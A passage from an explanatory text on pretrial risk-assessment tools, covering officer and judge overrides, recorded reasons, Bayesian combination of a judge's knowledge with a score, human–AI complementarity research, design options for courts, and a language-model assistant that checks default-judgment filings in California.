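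A judge should be able to tell why a field is blank. If Ellis's form has nothing under "family support", he may have none, may have declined to answer or may never have had the chance. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and some officers suspected jail staff of reporting refusals that never happened, to avoid fetching people. A public defender said that prosecutors and judges could hold a note about non-cooperation against a client.

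Another proposal is a better field that would record the fact, who supplied it, whether anyone checked it and which input it affects. For Ellis, the clerk might enter "in hospital on the date of the missed hearing; discharge letter; confirmed by phone; affects missed court in past two years". His mother's promise to drive him to court would go in the same field but be marked as unchecked.

### Overrides and approval

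Before a case reaches the mid-Atlantic judges, a pretrial officer may recommend overriding the tool if a supervisor approves. Officers do this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Riley's interviews suggest that one reason is fear of blame. An officer in Virginia said that when the tool recommended releasing someone accused of rape, he would recommend against release to protect his agency: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." A supervisor in the same agency has the same interest, and so little reason to object.

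The largest study of overrides comes from the federal supervision system, which covers people on probation or released from federal prison. Its tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), uses 15 items to sort people into four risk levels. With a supervisor's approval, officers can change someone's level either under a policy for certain groups, such as people convicted of sex offences, or at their own discretion if they write a full justification. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) tracked new arrests over two years among 259,571 people. Officers had overridden the tool for 10.6% of them.

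Canadian researchers have studied the Level of Service tools, a family of assessments for probation and prison. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) uses 40,539 records from the Ontario version. The table's other rows come from earlier studies that Cohen and colleagues review.

| Tool and group | People | Overridden | Share of overrides that raised the level | Accuracy after overrides |
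|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCRA, United States | 259,571 | 10.6% | Nearly all | Worse |
| Level of Service, Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Generally worse |
| Level of Service, another Canadian sample | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse |
| Level of Service youth version, sexual offences | 204 | 74% | All | Worse |
| Level of Service youth version, other offences | 184 | 42% | All | Worse |
| Ohio's youth tool | 11,008 | 7% | – | No clear change |

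Most of the overrides in the third row's sample were lenient, and accuracy still fell, so harshness can't be the whole explanation.

The federal figures look worst for a policy that involved hardly any individual judgment. The table below gives the AUC among people with overrides, first for the tool's levels and then for the levels officers assigned.

| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
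|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Under the sex-offence policy, officers put 93% of the group in the highest level. With nearly everyone at the same level, the levels could barely rank people by risk, so the AUC was bound to fall to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Discretionary overrides, which are closer to what a judge does, did less damage but still made the ranking worse, even though a supervisor had to approve each one. No study in either table compares offices that require approval with offices that don't, so approval may have stopped some bad overrides, but not enough of them.

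### A bad forecast or good supervision?

A higher level also means closer supervision, which could prevent arrests. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation for their results because 15.0% of people with overrides had a new arrest whether they are grouped by original or adjusted level. But both calculations count the same people and the same arrests, so the two rates would match no matter how many arrests supervision prevented.

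Evidence from Georgia is more favourable. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people on parole whose risk scores were next to a boundary between supervision levels. Officers gave 1,254 of them a stricter level than the tool recommended and 941 a more lenient one. After adjustment for differences in background, the rearrest rate over three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower for people given a stricter level, and not clearly different for those given a more lenient one.

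The researchers say that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but the officers still chose whom to supervise more strictly. The people they chose had more arrests for violence than those for whom they followed the tool, but they were also slightly older and had fewer drug and property arrests, which might have made them less likely to be arrested anyway. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose people they considered riskier, so the true benefit may be even larger. Their argument holds only if the officers were right about the risk, which the federal study calls into question. Powell works for the department that supervises these parolees.

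When a predicted outcome doesn't happen, neither study can show whether the forecast was wrong or supervision worked. A bail court would have the same difficulty if it reviewed its judges' orders for weekly phone calls.

Banning overrides would probably not remove discretion. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might manipulate the scores instead, and Riley found officers doing this in a state that allows overrides but limits them. Virginia's officers may override no more than 15% of recommendations. Some of them avoid the limit by writing their objections in the comments, which don't count toward it. The limit also applies regardless of how good the overrides are, and among the mid-Atlantic judges, the number of overrides didn't indicate their quality.

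A court can ask judges for reasons, but it can hardly require a supervisor's approval, because an official who could veto a judge's bail decision would effectively be the judge.

### What a recorded reason is worth

Cohen and colleagues sorted the reasons that officers gave for 11,502 discretionary overrides. Drug or alcohol problems appeared in 25% of them, mental health in 14%, and violent history and failure to comply with conditions in 12% each. More than half of the reasons concerned things that the PCRA already measured. An officer who raises someone's level because of drug use counts it twice if it has already raised the score.

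A reason code can expose double counting while the judge can still reconsider. Suppose Ellis's judge selects "missed court before" as the reason for ordering more supervision than the grid recommends. The screen could then show that the missed hearing already supplies two of his four points for missing court. The judge might still think the missed hearing deserves more weight, but would know that the formula had counted it. None of the override studies tested such a prompt.

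Some of the coded reasons also had little to do with risk. In about 9% of the federal overrides, officers mentioned electronic location monitoring, which creates more work for them whether or not the person is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues question whether workload should change anyone's level. Workload may be a fair reason to give an officer more time for a case, but anyone who later used these overrides to improve the formula would build staffing concerns into it.

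Broad codes are easy to count but hard to interpret. "Mental health" could describe a man who has stopped taking his medication, or a woman whose new clinic will remind her about court. If he is more likely than average to miss a hearing and she is less likely, the code may appear to predict nothing. Federal officers wrote long accounts of people's mental health problems even though their policy already had a category for severe mental illness. Cohen and colleagues suspect the officers felt that ticking a box was inadequate. A narrow code followed by a sentence of explanation would suit both the person writing and the person who later counts the codes.

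People also choose reasons after making up their minds. Some of the officers Riley interviewed admitted that they worried about public reaction or blame, but an officer would be unlikely to write "bad publicity" on a court form. Staff could partly address this by recording the facts before the hearing, so that a judge's stated reason refers to something already in the file. This would show that the judge hadn't gone looking for the fact afterwards, though it wouldn't prove that the fact decided the case.

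Some courts ask for reasons only when a judge is strict, as Kentucky did and as Harris County does on the hearing forms that Manchanda and colleagues read. The resulting records contain many arguments for strictness and few for leniency. To find out whether hospital letters matter, a court needs a record of every defendant who had one, including those for whom the judge followed the score. Judges should therefore have to fill in the fact fields in every case, even if they have to give an explanation only when they override the score.

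### Reviewing the records

About 100 staff, known as validators, routinely review RisCanvi's results. They compare the information colleagues have entered with the tool's risk level, and can change the level. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the final level matched the tool's in at least 95% of cases. The tool may usually be right, or validators may seldom check carefully. Martínez Cristóbal, writing about RisCanvi and another Spanish tool, argues that professionals have come to disregard their own judgment. The 95% figure is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it. A reviewer could learn more by checking the entries against the original documents in a random sample of cases where everyone agreed.

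Overrides can also be misguided. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, told AlgorithmWatch that staff protect against bias because they would assess an illiterate Afghan inmate differently from an Afghan industrial engineer, whatever the tool produced. But education is already one of the tool's inputs, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). Staff who adjust for it may be counting it twice, and only comparing the adjustments with outcomes would show whether they help. Castillo has also found that the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials, so a reviewer should check whether staff mostly raise its risk levels.

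Riley proposes four questions about any override: whether rules govern it, whether it leaves a record traceable to a person, who can see it, and whether it breaks a rule. A formal override in Virginia leaves a written justification for the court, but a changed answer about employment may leave nothing recognisable as an override. If reviewers count only formal overrides, an agency that disagrees with the algorithm can improve its figures by changing the inputs instead.

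Reviews can lead to rule changes. Studies of the federal system found that the PCRA could predict new arrests among people convicted of sex offences, and that many of them had lower arrest rates than other people under supervision. The system then stopped letting officers place people convicted of sex offences in the highest level straight away, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a level. Cohen and colleagues' study uses data from before this change, so it can't show whether the change helped.

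### When a reason becomes an input

A court could use its records to train a new formula in two ways. It could train the formula to predict when judges override, but the formula would then reproduce the judges' habits, including any double counting or racial bias. Or it could train the formula to predict missed hearings and test whether the recorded facts improve the predictions. Only the second approach can show that a fact is useful, though the test is harder because the court cannot observe whether jailed defendants would have missed hearings if released.

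A hypothetical county examines two reasons its judges often give. They cite a verified excuse for an earlier missed hearing as a reason for leniency, and the lack of a phone number as a reason to set bail. All the defendants in the table have the same score for missing court as Ellis, a 4. Among those with neither fact, nearly all of whom the judges released, 36% missed court.

| | Verified excuse | No phone number |
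|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 210 | 2,000 |
| Released | 200 | 1,200 |
| Released and missed court | 36 (18%) | 444 (37%) |
| Lowest possible rate if all were released | 17% | 22% |
| Highest possible rate if all were released | 22% | 62% |

The last two rows show the results if none of the jailed defendants would have missed court and if all of them would have. For defendants with a verified excuse, the rate hardly changes, because judges jailed only ten of them. Even the highest possible rate is far below 36%, so the excuse predicts better attendance.

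The 37% for people without a phone covers only those released, and the 800 in jail could have been much riskier. Suppose the county assigns cases to judges at random, and its most lenient judges saw 400 of these defendants. They released 380, of whom 140 missed court. The rate for all 400 must then be between 35% and 40%, close to the 36% for everybody else. The lack of a phone number adds little or nothing to the score, and the county should tell its judges so. It still matters in practice, because a defendant without a phone can't get text reminders.

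The verified excuse is a good candidate for an input, but the county would first have to define which excuses count and who checks them, then test the new formula on later cases. Defendants who can produce a letter may also have an organised relative or an attentive lawyer, and the relative may be what gets them to court. Once lawyers know that an excuse lowers the score, they will submit more excuses, including weaker ones, and the 18% may rise. The county could also disregard a missed hearing when the excuse is sound. How much the excuse should change the judge's estimate for one defendant is a separate calculation.

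A recorded reason can also carry past bias into the formula. Suppose officers are quicker to write "uncooperative" about Black defendants, and police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct. That label will then predict new arrests, and a formula that includes it will give Black defendants more points even if they behave no differently from anyone else. Singh and Castillo warn that arrest data can reinforce bias in this way. RisCanvi instead counts a person as reoffending only if he returns to prison to serve a new sentence. An arrest therefore doesn't count unless a court also sentences him, though courts can be biased too.

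This stricter definition makes retraining slow. People sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which is not reoffending. Staff therefore have to apply complicated legal rules to each case, and they seldom have time. The data behind the current version of RisCanvi cover only about a thousand releases. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the rules, asked specialists to check samples of its results, and corrected it until it matched their judgments. It labelled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. Since the definition covers reoffending within five years, the results for 2019 were not complete until 2024.

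They used the larger dataset to build simple points systems that were more accurate than the current tool and had smaller differences in error rates between groups, though so far only on past records. They also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score. A bail court could similarly require that a verified excuse never count against anyone.

Like the decision trees in Harris County, retrained formulas can be about equally accurate but disagree about some individuals. Singh and Castillo found less disagreement than in the theoretical worst case, and proposed giving each person the lowest risk that any of the formulas assigns. In court, this would settle some close cases in the defendant's favour without the judge having to choose between formulas.

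Bail courts learn their outcomes within months, but they too must decide what to count as a failure. If Ellis is in hospital again on the day of his next hearing, the database will probably record another failure to appear. A formula trained on that record would treat him like someone who ran away. The clerk who accepts his letter should correct the recorded outcome as well as the input.

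## Combining the judge's knowledge with the score

In the hypothetical county that kept records of its judges' reasons, 36% of defendants with Ellis's score missed court, but only 18% of those who also had a verified excuse for an earlier absence did. With those figures on the screen, Ellis's judge could use the lower one. But most facts that come up at a hearing are too unusual for anyone to have compiled figures on them, so the judge has to decide how much a new fact should change the score.

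### The odds rule

Probability theory has an exact answer, known as Bayes' rule. It works with odds instead of percentages:

new odds = score's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the new fact is among defendants who miss court, divided by how common it is among those who attend. Both groups must have the same recorded information. In the earlier notation, where *X* is the recorded information, *U* the new fact and *Y* = 1 a missed hearing, the ratio is *P*(*U* | *Y* = 1, *X*) / *P*(*U* | *Y* = 0, *X*).

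Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same record and a score that means a 20% risk of missing court. Of these, 200 will miss court and 800 will attend. Suppose 60 of the 200 (30%) have no fixed address, compared with 120 of the 800 (15%). Having no fixed address is twice as common among those who miss court, so it doubles the odds from 0.25 (0.20 / 0.80) to 0.50, which is a risk of 33%. A direct count gives the same result, because 60 of the 180 people with no fixed address miss court.

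A ratio below 1 lowers the risk. Ellis's excuse takes the odds from 0.56 (36%) to 0.22 (18%), so its ratio is about 0.39. If the same ratio held for a defendant whose score corresponded to a 20% risk, his risk would fall to about 9%. The excuse lowers Ellis's risk by 18 percentage points but the other man's by only 11, so a judge who subtracted 18 points in both cases would underestimate the second man's risk.

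A vivid fact can have a ratio close to 1 and so barely change the estimate. If nearly every defendant's mother promises to drive him to court, the promise is about as common among defendants who miss court as among those who attend, however sincere she sounds. Meehl's broken leg is stronger evidence than almost anything a judge hears at a bail hearing. It lowers the professor's chance of going to the cinema from 90% to 2%, which takes a ratio of about 1/440.

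### Counting the same fact twice

People who misapply the rule have usually forgotten that the ratio depends on what the score already contains. Suppose a jail officer has written "unreliable" on a defendant's form. Among all defendants, that note is twice as common for people who go on to miss court as for people who attend. But officers write it mostly about people who have missed court before, and the score already counts missed hearings. Among the 1,000 defendants with the same record, 72 of the 200 who will miss court have the note (36%), and so do 240 of the 800 who will attend (30%). The correct ratio is therefore 1.2, and the risk rises from 20% to 23%.

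A judge who used the ratio of 2 would arrive at 33%. In the county that supervises anyone above 25%, that mistake would turn a release without conditions into a release with regular reporting. This is double counting, the error that the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city may have made with pending charges. It is hard to notice because the note is correlated with missed hearings and so seems like new evidence.

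The judge's own facts can also overlap. Suppose that having no phone, having no fixed address and having no job each have a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying all three gives 3.4, which raises a 20% risk to 46%. If all three are mostly signs that the defendant is homeless, the right combined ratio may be close to 1.5, which would raise the risk to only 27%.

Two warnings based on separate evidence, though, can be far stronger together than either is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy patients, so each flag has a ratio of 70. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If both had read the same X-ray, the second flag would add very little. Violent arrests are also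 rare, so a judge who sees a violence flag and an alarming police report should find out whether both rest on the same old conviction.

Nobody will know these ratios precisely in a five-minute hearing, but the judge can still ask roughly how much more common this fact would be among people *with this record* who miss court than among those who attend.

### What people do instead

Most people probably take an average. They start with their own estimate and the tool's, and settle somewhere between them:

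final estimate = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × tool's estimate

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people use about the same weight *w* in every case, whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice weighting.

A judge who always averages her own estimate with the score gives the tool too much weight when she has real information to add and too little when she has none. Suppose she reads Ellis's letter and correctly puts his risk at 18%, but his score is 36%, so she settles on 27%. In the county with the 25% threshold, he has to report to an officer when he should have gone home without conditions. The next defendant has the same score and no letter. She knows nothing about him beyond his record, which looks to her like a 60% risk, so she settles on 48% when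 she should have stayed at 36%.

The researchers tested this online by asking people to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to use a fixed weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm had used reduced error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it worked, probably because they could then tell which of their own facts the algorithm hadn't used. The PSA report already lists its nine inputs, so courts that use it can show judges which facts the score includes.

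Nobody knows how much of that 25% would carry over to a courtroom. Sales figures come back quickly, and forecasters aren't judging a person whose race or family might sway them.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied a task much closer to bail. They built a risk model from the records of 47,141 released felony defendants, using five facts about each. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as that of the tools in use. Then 554 online workers each read 25 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested. About half saw the model's estimates. Workers could earn up to $2 extra for accurate answers.

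Participants who saw the model's score still predicted less accurately than the model. The more confident people were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinion of the model's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy. Green and Chen measured the score's influence by dividing the shift it caused by the shift that full agreement would have required. If people without the score averaged 30%, the score was 50%, and people who saw it averaged 40%, the influence was one half. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 25.9% greater for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score when the defendant was Black.

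These participants saw only the model's five facts plus race and gender, so they had almost nothing to add, and their best strategy was more or less to copy the score. The experiment is good evidence that people weigh a score badly, but it doesn't show how well they use information the score leaves out, such as a hospital letter. Green and Chen also caution that judges may behave differently from online workers.

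A follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the score for bail and loan decisions. Nearly all of them made people more accurate. But people didn't learn when to trust the model under any of them, and racial bias in how people used it persisted under all of them.

Professionals seem to have this problem too. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's predictions. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading and did not account for the information the two shared. These errors can partly cancel, because double counting a source does less harm when a person gives that source too little weight.

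### When two forecasts beat one

Complementarity is uncommon. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Theorists have recently tried to explain why, and when to expect better results.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the answer depends on overlap, which they define as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person and the AI each average equally reliable clues about the same quantity. The person then treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and so counts every shared clue twice.

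In an invented example, a judge has 16 clues and no prior opinion. The tool has 4, 12 or 20 clues, and the judge already knows three quarters of them. The table gives the average squared error, scaled so that one clue alone would give 100.

| Tool's clues | Judge alone | Tool alone | Judge who double counts | Perfect combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (3 shared) | 6.25 | 25.00 | 6.50 | 5.88 |
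| 12 (9 shared) | 6.25 | 8.33 | 5.87 | 5.26 |
| 20 (15 shared) | 6.25 | 5.00 | 5.09 | 4.76 |

The judge does slightly worse with the weakest tool, even though it contains a clue she lacked. With the middling tool, she does better than either would alone. The strongest tool does better without her, even though she has a clue it lacks that a perfect combination would use. Amin and colleagues derive the same progression for intermediate levels of overlap. With low overlap, even a weak tool helps. With high overlap, if the person double counts, the best option is always the person alone or the tool alone.

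They conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, automation will eventually be the better choice in every case. That follows from the model, but the model optimizes only for accuracy. It leaves out the reasons for having a judge that would still apply if forecasts were perfect, such as a hearing and an explanation. Bail is also a choice among a few orders, so a slightly better estimate often doesn't change the decision.

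The theory is more immediately useful when a court is buying a tool. A new version may have a higher AUC only because it makes better use of facts the judge already sees. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much one source of information could add to another. It calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do with a person's past decisions alone, then with those decisions plus the AI's predictions. The difference is the most the AI could contribute. In the paper's online experiment, the AI model that could contribute more by this measure improved people's decisions more. A county with good records could compare two tools this way, though it would again lack outcomes for the people in jail.

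Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, point to a different obstacle, which is that people seldom know how good the AI is at their particular task. A court that imports the PSA is in this position until it checks the scores against local outcomes. Even a perfectly rational judge can then be sure of gaining from the tool only if

shared error < tool's signal × judge's noise

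The shared error is the most that the tool's and the judge's mistakes could plausibly move together. The tool's signal is the weakest plausible link between its predictions and the truth. The judge's noise is the share of the variation in her forecasts that is error. If the tool tends to be wrong about different people from the judge, the left side is zero or negative and the condition is easy to meet. If both are wrong about the same defendants, only a judge who forecasts poorly is sure to benefit.

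Byun and Wilder examined forecasting and social-science data comparing people with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that their errors were positively correlated, which makes their judgments harder to combine. Telling the model to focus on what other forecasters might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A points system like the PSA may well make different mistakes from a judge, since it doesn't use the defendant's appearance or the police report, but nobody has published the comparison for bail.

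In an older model of the same problem, from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022), the ideal team always relies on whichever partner is more accurate for the type of case at hand. The researchers doubt that people use advice this way. Several proposed designs are meant to bring people closer to this ideal.

### Six designs for a court

| Design | What the software takes in | What it works out | What the judge gets |
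|---|---|---|---|
| Selective advice | The record, sometimes with the judge's first view | Whether advice is likely to improve the decision | A recommendation or nothing |
| Highlighting | The whole record | Which few facts would tell a reader most | Those facts and no score |
| Look-alike cases | Records, past outcomes and judges' forecasts | Where judges can separate cases that the model can't | A score, and a note on how much to trust it |
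| Case assignment | The record | Whether a person or the model is likely to do better | Only the cases meant for a person |
| Judge first | The judge's own estimate | The gap between the estimate and the score | The score, once the estimate is in |
| Adjustment only | The judge's correction for new facts | The score with the correction applied | A combined estimate |

Researchers have studied these designs mathematically, in simulations, or with online workers, students and radiologists. No published trial appears to have tested any of them on judges deciding real cases. No court has ruled on the designs themselves, so the legal limits suggested below are inferences from the rules on hearings, scores and equal treatment.

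### Advice only where it helps

McLaughlin and Spiess, whose work Guo and Spiess cite, ask how a designer should change recommendations when people respond to them in biased ways. A judge might hesitate to depart from a printed recommendation because doing so would look bad if the defendant then fled. The recommendation therefore both informs the judge and puts pressure on them. Suppose that for defendants at one score level, judges make 80 good decisions in 100 without a recommendation and 76 with one, because they stop making some sensible exceptions. At another level, the recommendation raises the number from 60 to 72. The court should then print the recommendation only for defendants at the second level.

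The court would need a randomized trial to find those numbers. The Wisconsin and Utah trials withheld the PSA at random, so their data might be a starting point. The New York results also offer a hint, because the clearest mistakes there involved the safest and riskiest defendants. A cautious version would show a score only for defendants at those extremes.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which the algorithm received a person's initial prediction before deciding whether to give advice. It gave advice mainly when its assessment was more accurate than the person's, and withheld advice that would have misled them. People also responded more strongly to advice when it came less often. If judges respond the same way, a tool used in every case would lose some of its effect, one of the possibilities Raji and Liu raised about the court trials.

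If the tool shows a recommendation only when it differs from the judge's decision, she will soon read a blank screen as approval. The court would also have to be careful about the rule for hiding recommendations. Even if an experiment found that they improved decisions only for white defendants, an American court almost certainly could not show or hide them by race. Nor could it let the prosecutor see a score that the defence never saw, if the judge was going to rely on it.

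### Facts instead of a score

Guo and Spiess propose software that reads the whole record, picks out the few facts that matter most in that case, and shows them to the person deciding instead of giving a prediction. The facts are easy to verify, unlike a summary written by a language model, and the person can combine them with whatever else she knows.

For Ellis, the screen might show "missed one hearing, eight months ago" and "charge pending" but leave out his lack of violent convictions. What Guo and Spiess call a sophisticated reader would notice the omission and infer that there was nothing violent to report. A naive reader would fill the gap with the average for people like Ellis. Software designed for sophisticated readers can do extremely badly with naive ones, and the best selection of facts for sophisticated readers can be too complex to compute. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend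 designing for naive readers.

A simulation of the idea used about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and 44 facts about each. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half, compared with showing the same ten every time. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. More facts can hurt a simulated reader who takes each at face value and can't see how they cancel out. A bail judge faces something similar when the screen shows a warrant for a missed hearing but not the jail record that explains it.

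Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, add that the best facts to show depend on how the reader interprets them. In their example, a doctor can order three tests. The most informative should have a weight of 0.3, but the doctor gives it 0.8. She slightly overrates the weakest test and reads the middle one correctly. Her average squared error is 0.2525 if she sees all three results, but 0.0925 if the software hides the most informative one. If she learns a test's true weight after using it once, seeing all three results eliminates her errors from the second patient on, whereas hiding the most informative one keeps her error at 0.09 per patient. Showing all three therefore produces less total error over three or more patients.

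That argument for patience is weaker in a bail court, where judges get little feedback. But a court could hardly hide pending charges from judges who overreact to them, because the prosecutor would mention the charges anyway and the law often requires judges to consider particular facts, such as ability to pay in Texas. Software can lawfully highlight facts to guide readers through a file that everyone can still open, but it could not control what the judge or the defence is allowed to know.

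Highlighting differs from the usual explanation, which shows how much each input contributed to a score. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the score, because the software computed the explanation from them. It can help real people only by getting them to use information they already had but neglected. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

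### Cases the model cannot tell apart

A model gives the same answer for any two defendants whose records match, and may treat many others as nearly identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look within these groups for signs that a person can still tell the cases apart. Amin and colleagues summarize the method as finding the cases that one party cannot distinguish and using the other party's prediction for them.

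Suppose a county asks its judges to write "low" or "high" beside every risk score. In this invented example, among people with one missed hearing, 20% of those marked "low" and 45% of those marked "high" miss court. Judges evidently hear something useful in these cases, perhaps the reason for the absence. Among people with no record, the figures are 8% and 9%, so whatever the judges are reacting to hardly matters. The county can use these results to see where its judges add useful information, without having to identify that information.

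This design is attractive for courts because nobody has to anticipate facts such as hospital letters. But it needs outcomes for many defendants in each group, and fewer will be available for the "highs" because judges will have jailed more of them. A judge who is right about people with one missed hearing may also stop being right when a new defence office opens or the court starts sending text messages, so the county would have to keep checking.

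The fully automatic version would use the judge's forecast in one group and ignore it in the other. It would then decide some people's liberty against the judge's opinion, which is hard to reconcile with the ban in *Loomis* on determinative scores, or with the European requirement that a human make the final decision. Telling judges the results for each group avoids this problem but relies on them to use those results.

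### Dividing up the cases

Agarwal and colleagues found that, unless radiologists could overcome their errors, it was best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to both. Computer scientists call one version of this learning to defer. The model decides the cases it handles well and passes the rest to a person without sharing its prediction, so the person can't double count it.

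Automatic release raises different legal issues from automatic jailing because it takes much less from defendants than jailing them without a hearing before anyone with the power to decide. Harris County already has a rule that releases most people charged with misdemeanours without a hearing. A county could extend this to everyone with a very low score, which would leave its judges more time for other defendants. Victims might object that nobody had listened to them. Judges would also need to know that the lowest-scoring defendants had already been released, or they might start treating the safest of those remaining as dangerous by comparison.

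A bolder plan would also divide cases by judge and let only judges with a good record override the tool. Existing estimates of individual judges' skill are too imprecise for this, and better data would not make it lawful. The power to set bail comes with the office, and a court administrator has no evident authority to take it from a judge because of a statistical estimate. Defendants with the same letter would also have different rights depending on which judge heard their case. A court could still offer the weaker judges training, or privately show every judge her own results.

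### Asking the judge before or after

A simpler change is to ask for the judge's estimate before showing her the score, in the hope that she won't start from the score. The evidence that this is necessary is weak. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) tested whether lay participants predicting rearrests responded differently to the tool if they first recorded a provisional answer, and found that participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions.

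It also found that people often predicted a rearrest even when they put the chance well below 50%. Asking a judge whether Ellis will come back to court could therefore make the judge seem more pessimistic than asking for a percentage would. A form that records the judge's view should ask for the percentage.

The better reason to ask for the judge's estimate first is that it records what she thought without the tool. The county could then measure what she adds, using the matched pairs described earlier or the look-alike groups. The timing also matters legally, because if she had to enter "45%" before Ellis's lawyer had spoken, he could fairly complain that she had decided before hearing him. She should give her estimate after both sides have finished and before she sees the score, which is awkward in courts where the score arrives with the file.

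An alternative is to show the judge the score from the start and ask only for a correction. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking them how much to correct the algorithm's forecast for information that only they have. The paper shows mathematically that asking for the correction works better when people are erratic in how they use the data that the algorithm also has. Experiments with students and online workers supported this.

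Suppose three judges agree that Ellis's letter has a likelihood ratio of 0.39, but judge his risk from his record alone to be 25%, 40% and 55%. Their complete forecasts are then about 12%, 21% and 32%. If they supply only the ratio and the software applies it to the score's 36%, all three get 18%. The advantage of asking only for the ratio shrinks if judges are as erratic about letters as they are about records, and it disappears for anyone who is perfectly consistent.

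Balakrishnan and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment. They steered participants away from averaging and toward departing from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, and prediction error fell by 34%. A court could train its judges to do the same. Before changing the score, a judge would name the fact, check whether it is among the tool's inputs, and ask how informative it is about people who share that record. The training would cost little, though a judge could still convince herself that a face or a tone of voice was private information.

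A court could build the calculation into the field where the clerk enters a verified excuse, so that 36% and 18% appear side by side. The 18% still could not determine the judge's order, because it estimates only whether Ellis will come to court, and the judge may have a lawful reason to order something that neither number would justify.

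## Court assistants that read the case file

A field for verified excuses works only if somebody fills it in. If Ellis's lawyer has already filed the hospital letter with the court, a large language model might find it without a clerk's help. These models process ordinary text, so they can use documents that can't be entered in a points table.

A court could ask a model to summarize the arresting officer's affidavit, check the file against a list of legal requirements, or turn the narrative into yes-or-no inputs for a risk formula. Judges in the Utah trial decided from written files alone, so a model could have processed nearly everything they saw, but it would miss more in a courtroom where people speak.

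| Fact about Ellis | Points tool | Language model with the case file |
|---|---|---|
| He missed a hearing eight months ago | Counts it | Can find it |
| He threatened nobody, according to the affidavit | Ignores it | Can find it |
| He was in hospital that day, and the letter is in the file | Ignores it | Can find it |
| He was in hospital that day, but the letter is in his lawyer's bag | Ignores it | Cannot find it until somebody files it |
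| His mother promises the judge that she will drive him to court | Ignores it | Cannot find it until somebody writes it down |

Transcription could change the last row. British courts are piloting it alongside document summaries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). But a bail judge usually decides within minutes of hearing the promise, so the transcript would have to be almost instant.

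Turning narratives into inputs also introduces errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 affidavits describe a threat. A model finds 90 of them but also reports a threat in 5% of the other 900. That makes 135 reports, of which 45, or one in three, are wrong. Even a correct report gives only the officer's version. A judge who reads the affidavit after the formula has counted the threat may count it again.

### Checking debt claims in California

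One of the most fully described court assistants deals with debt rather than bail. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which lets the company collect without a trial. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues point out in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* that fewer than 9% of defendants in California debt cases respond. Court staff therefore have to find the defects a defendant's lawyer would have raised, with a few minutes per case. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, audited 100 default judgments from one California court. They found 37 cases in which the company should first have corrected its papers, four in which it had asked for too much, and four in which it should have got nothing.

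The Default Assistant starts with the PDFs in the case file, about 55 pages on average. Software converts them to text, including scanned pages, and searches for the four or ten pages most relevant to each legal question. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the question. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find, which stops the model from citing a passage that doesn't exist. The model uses what remains to answer "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links. The reviewer can open the original page, see the passage highlighted, and reject the answer.

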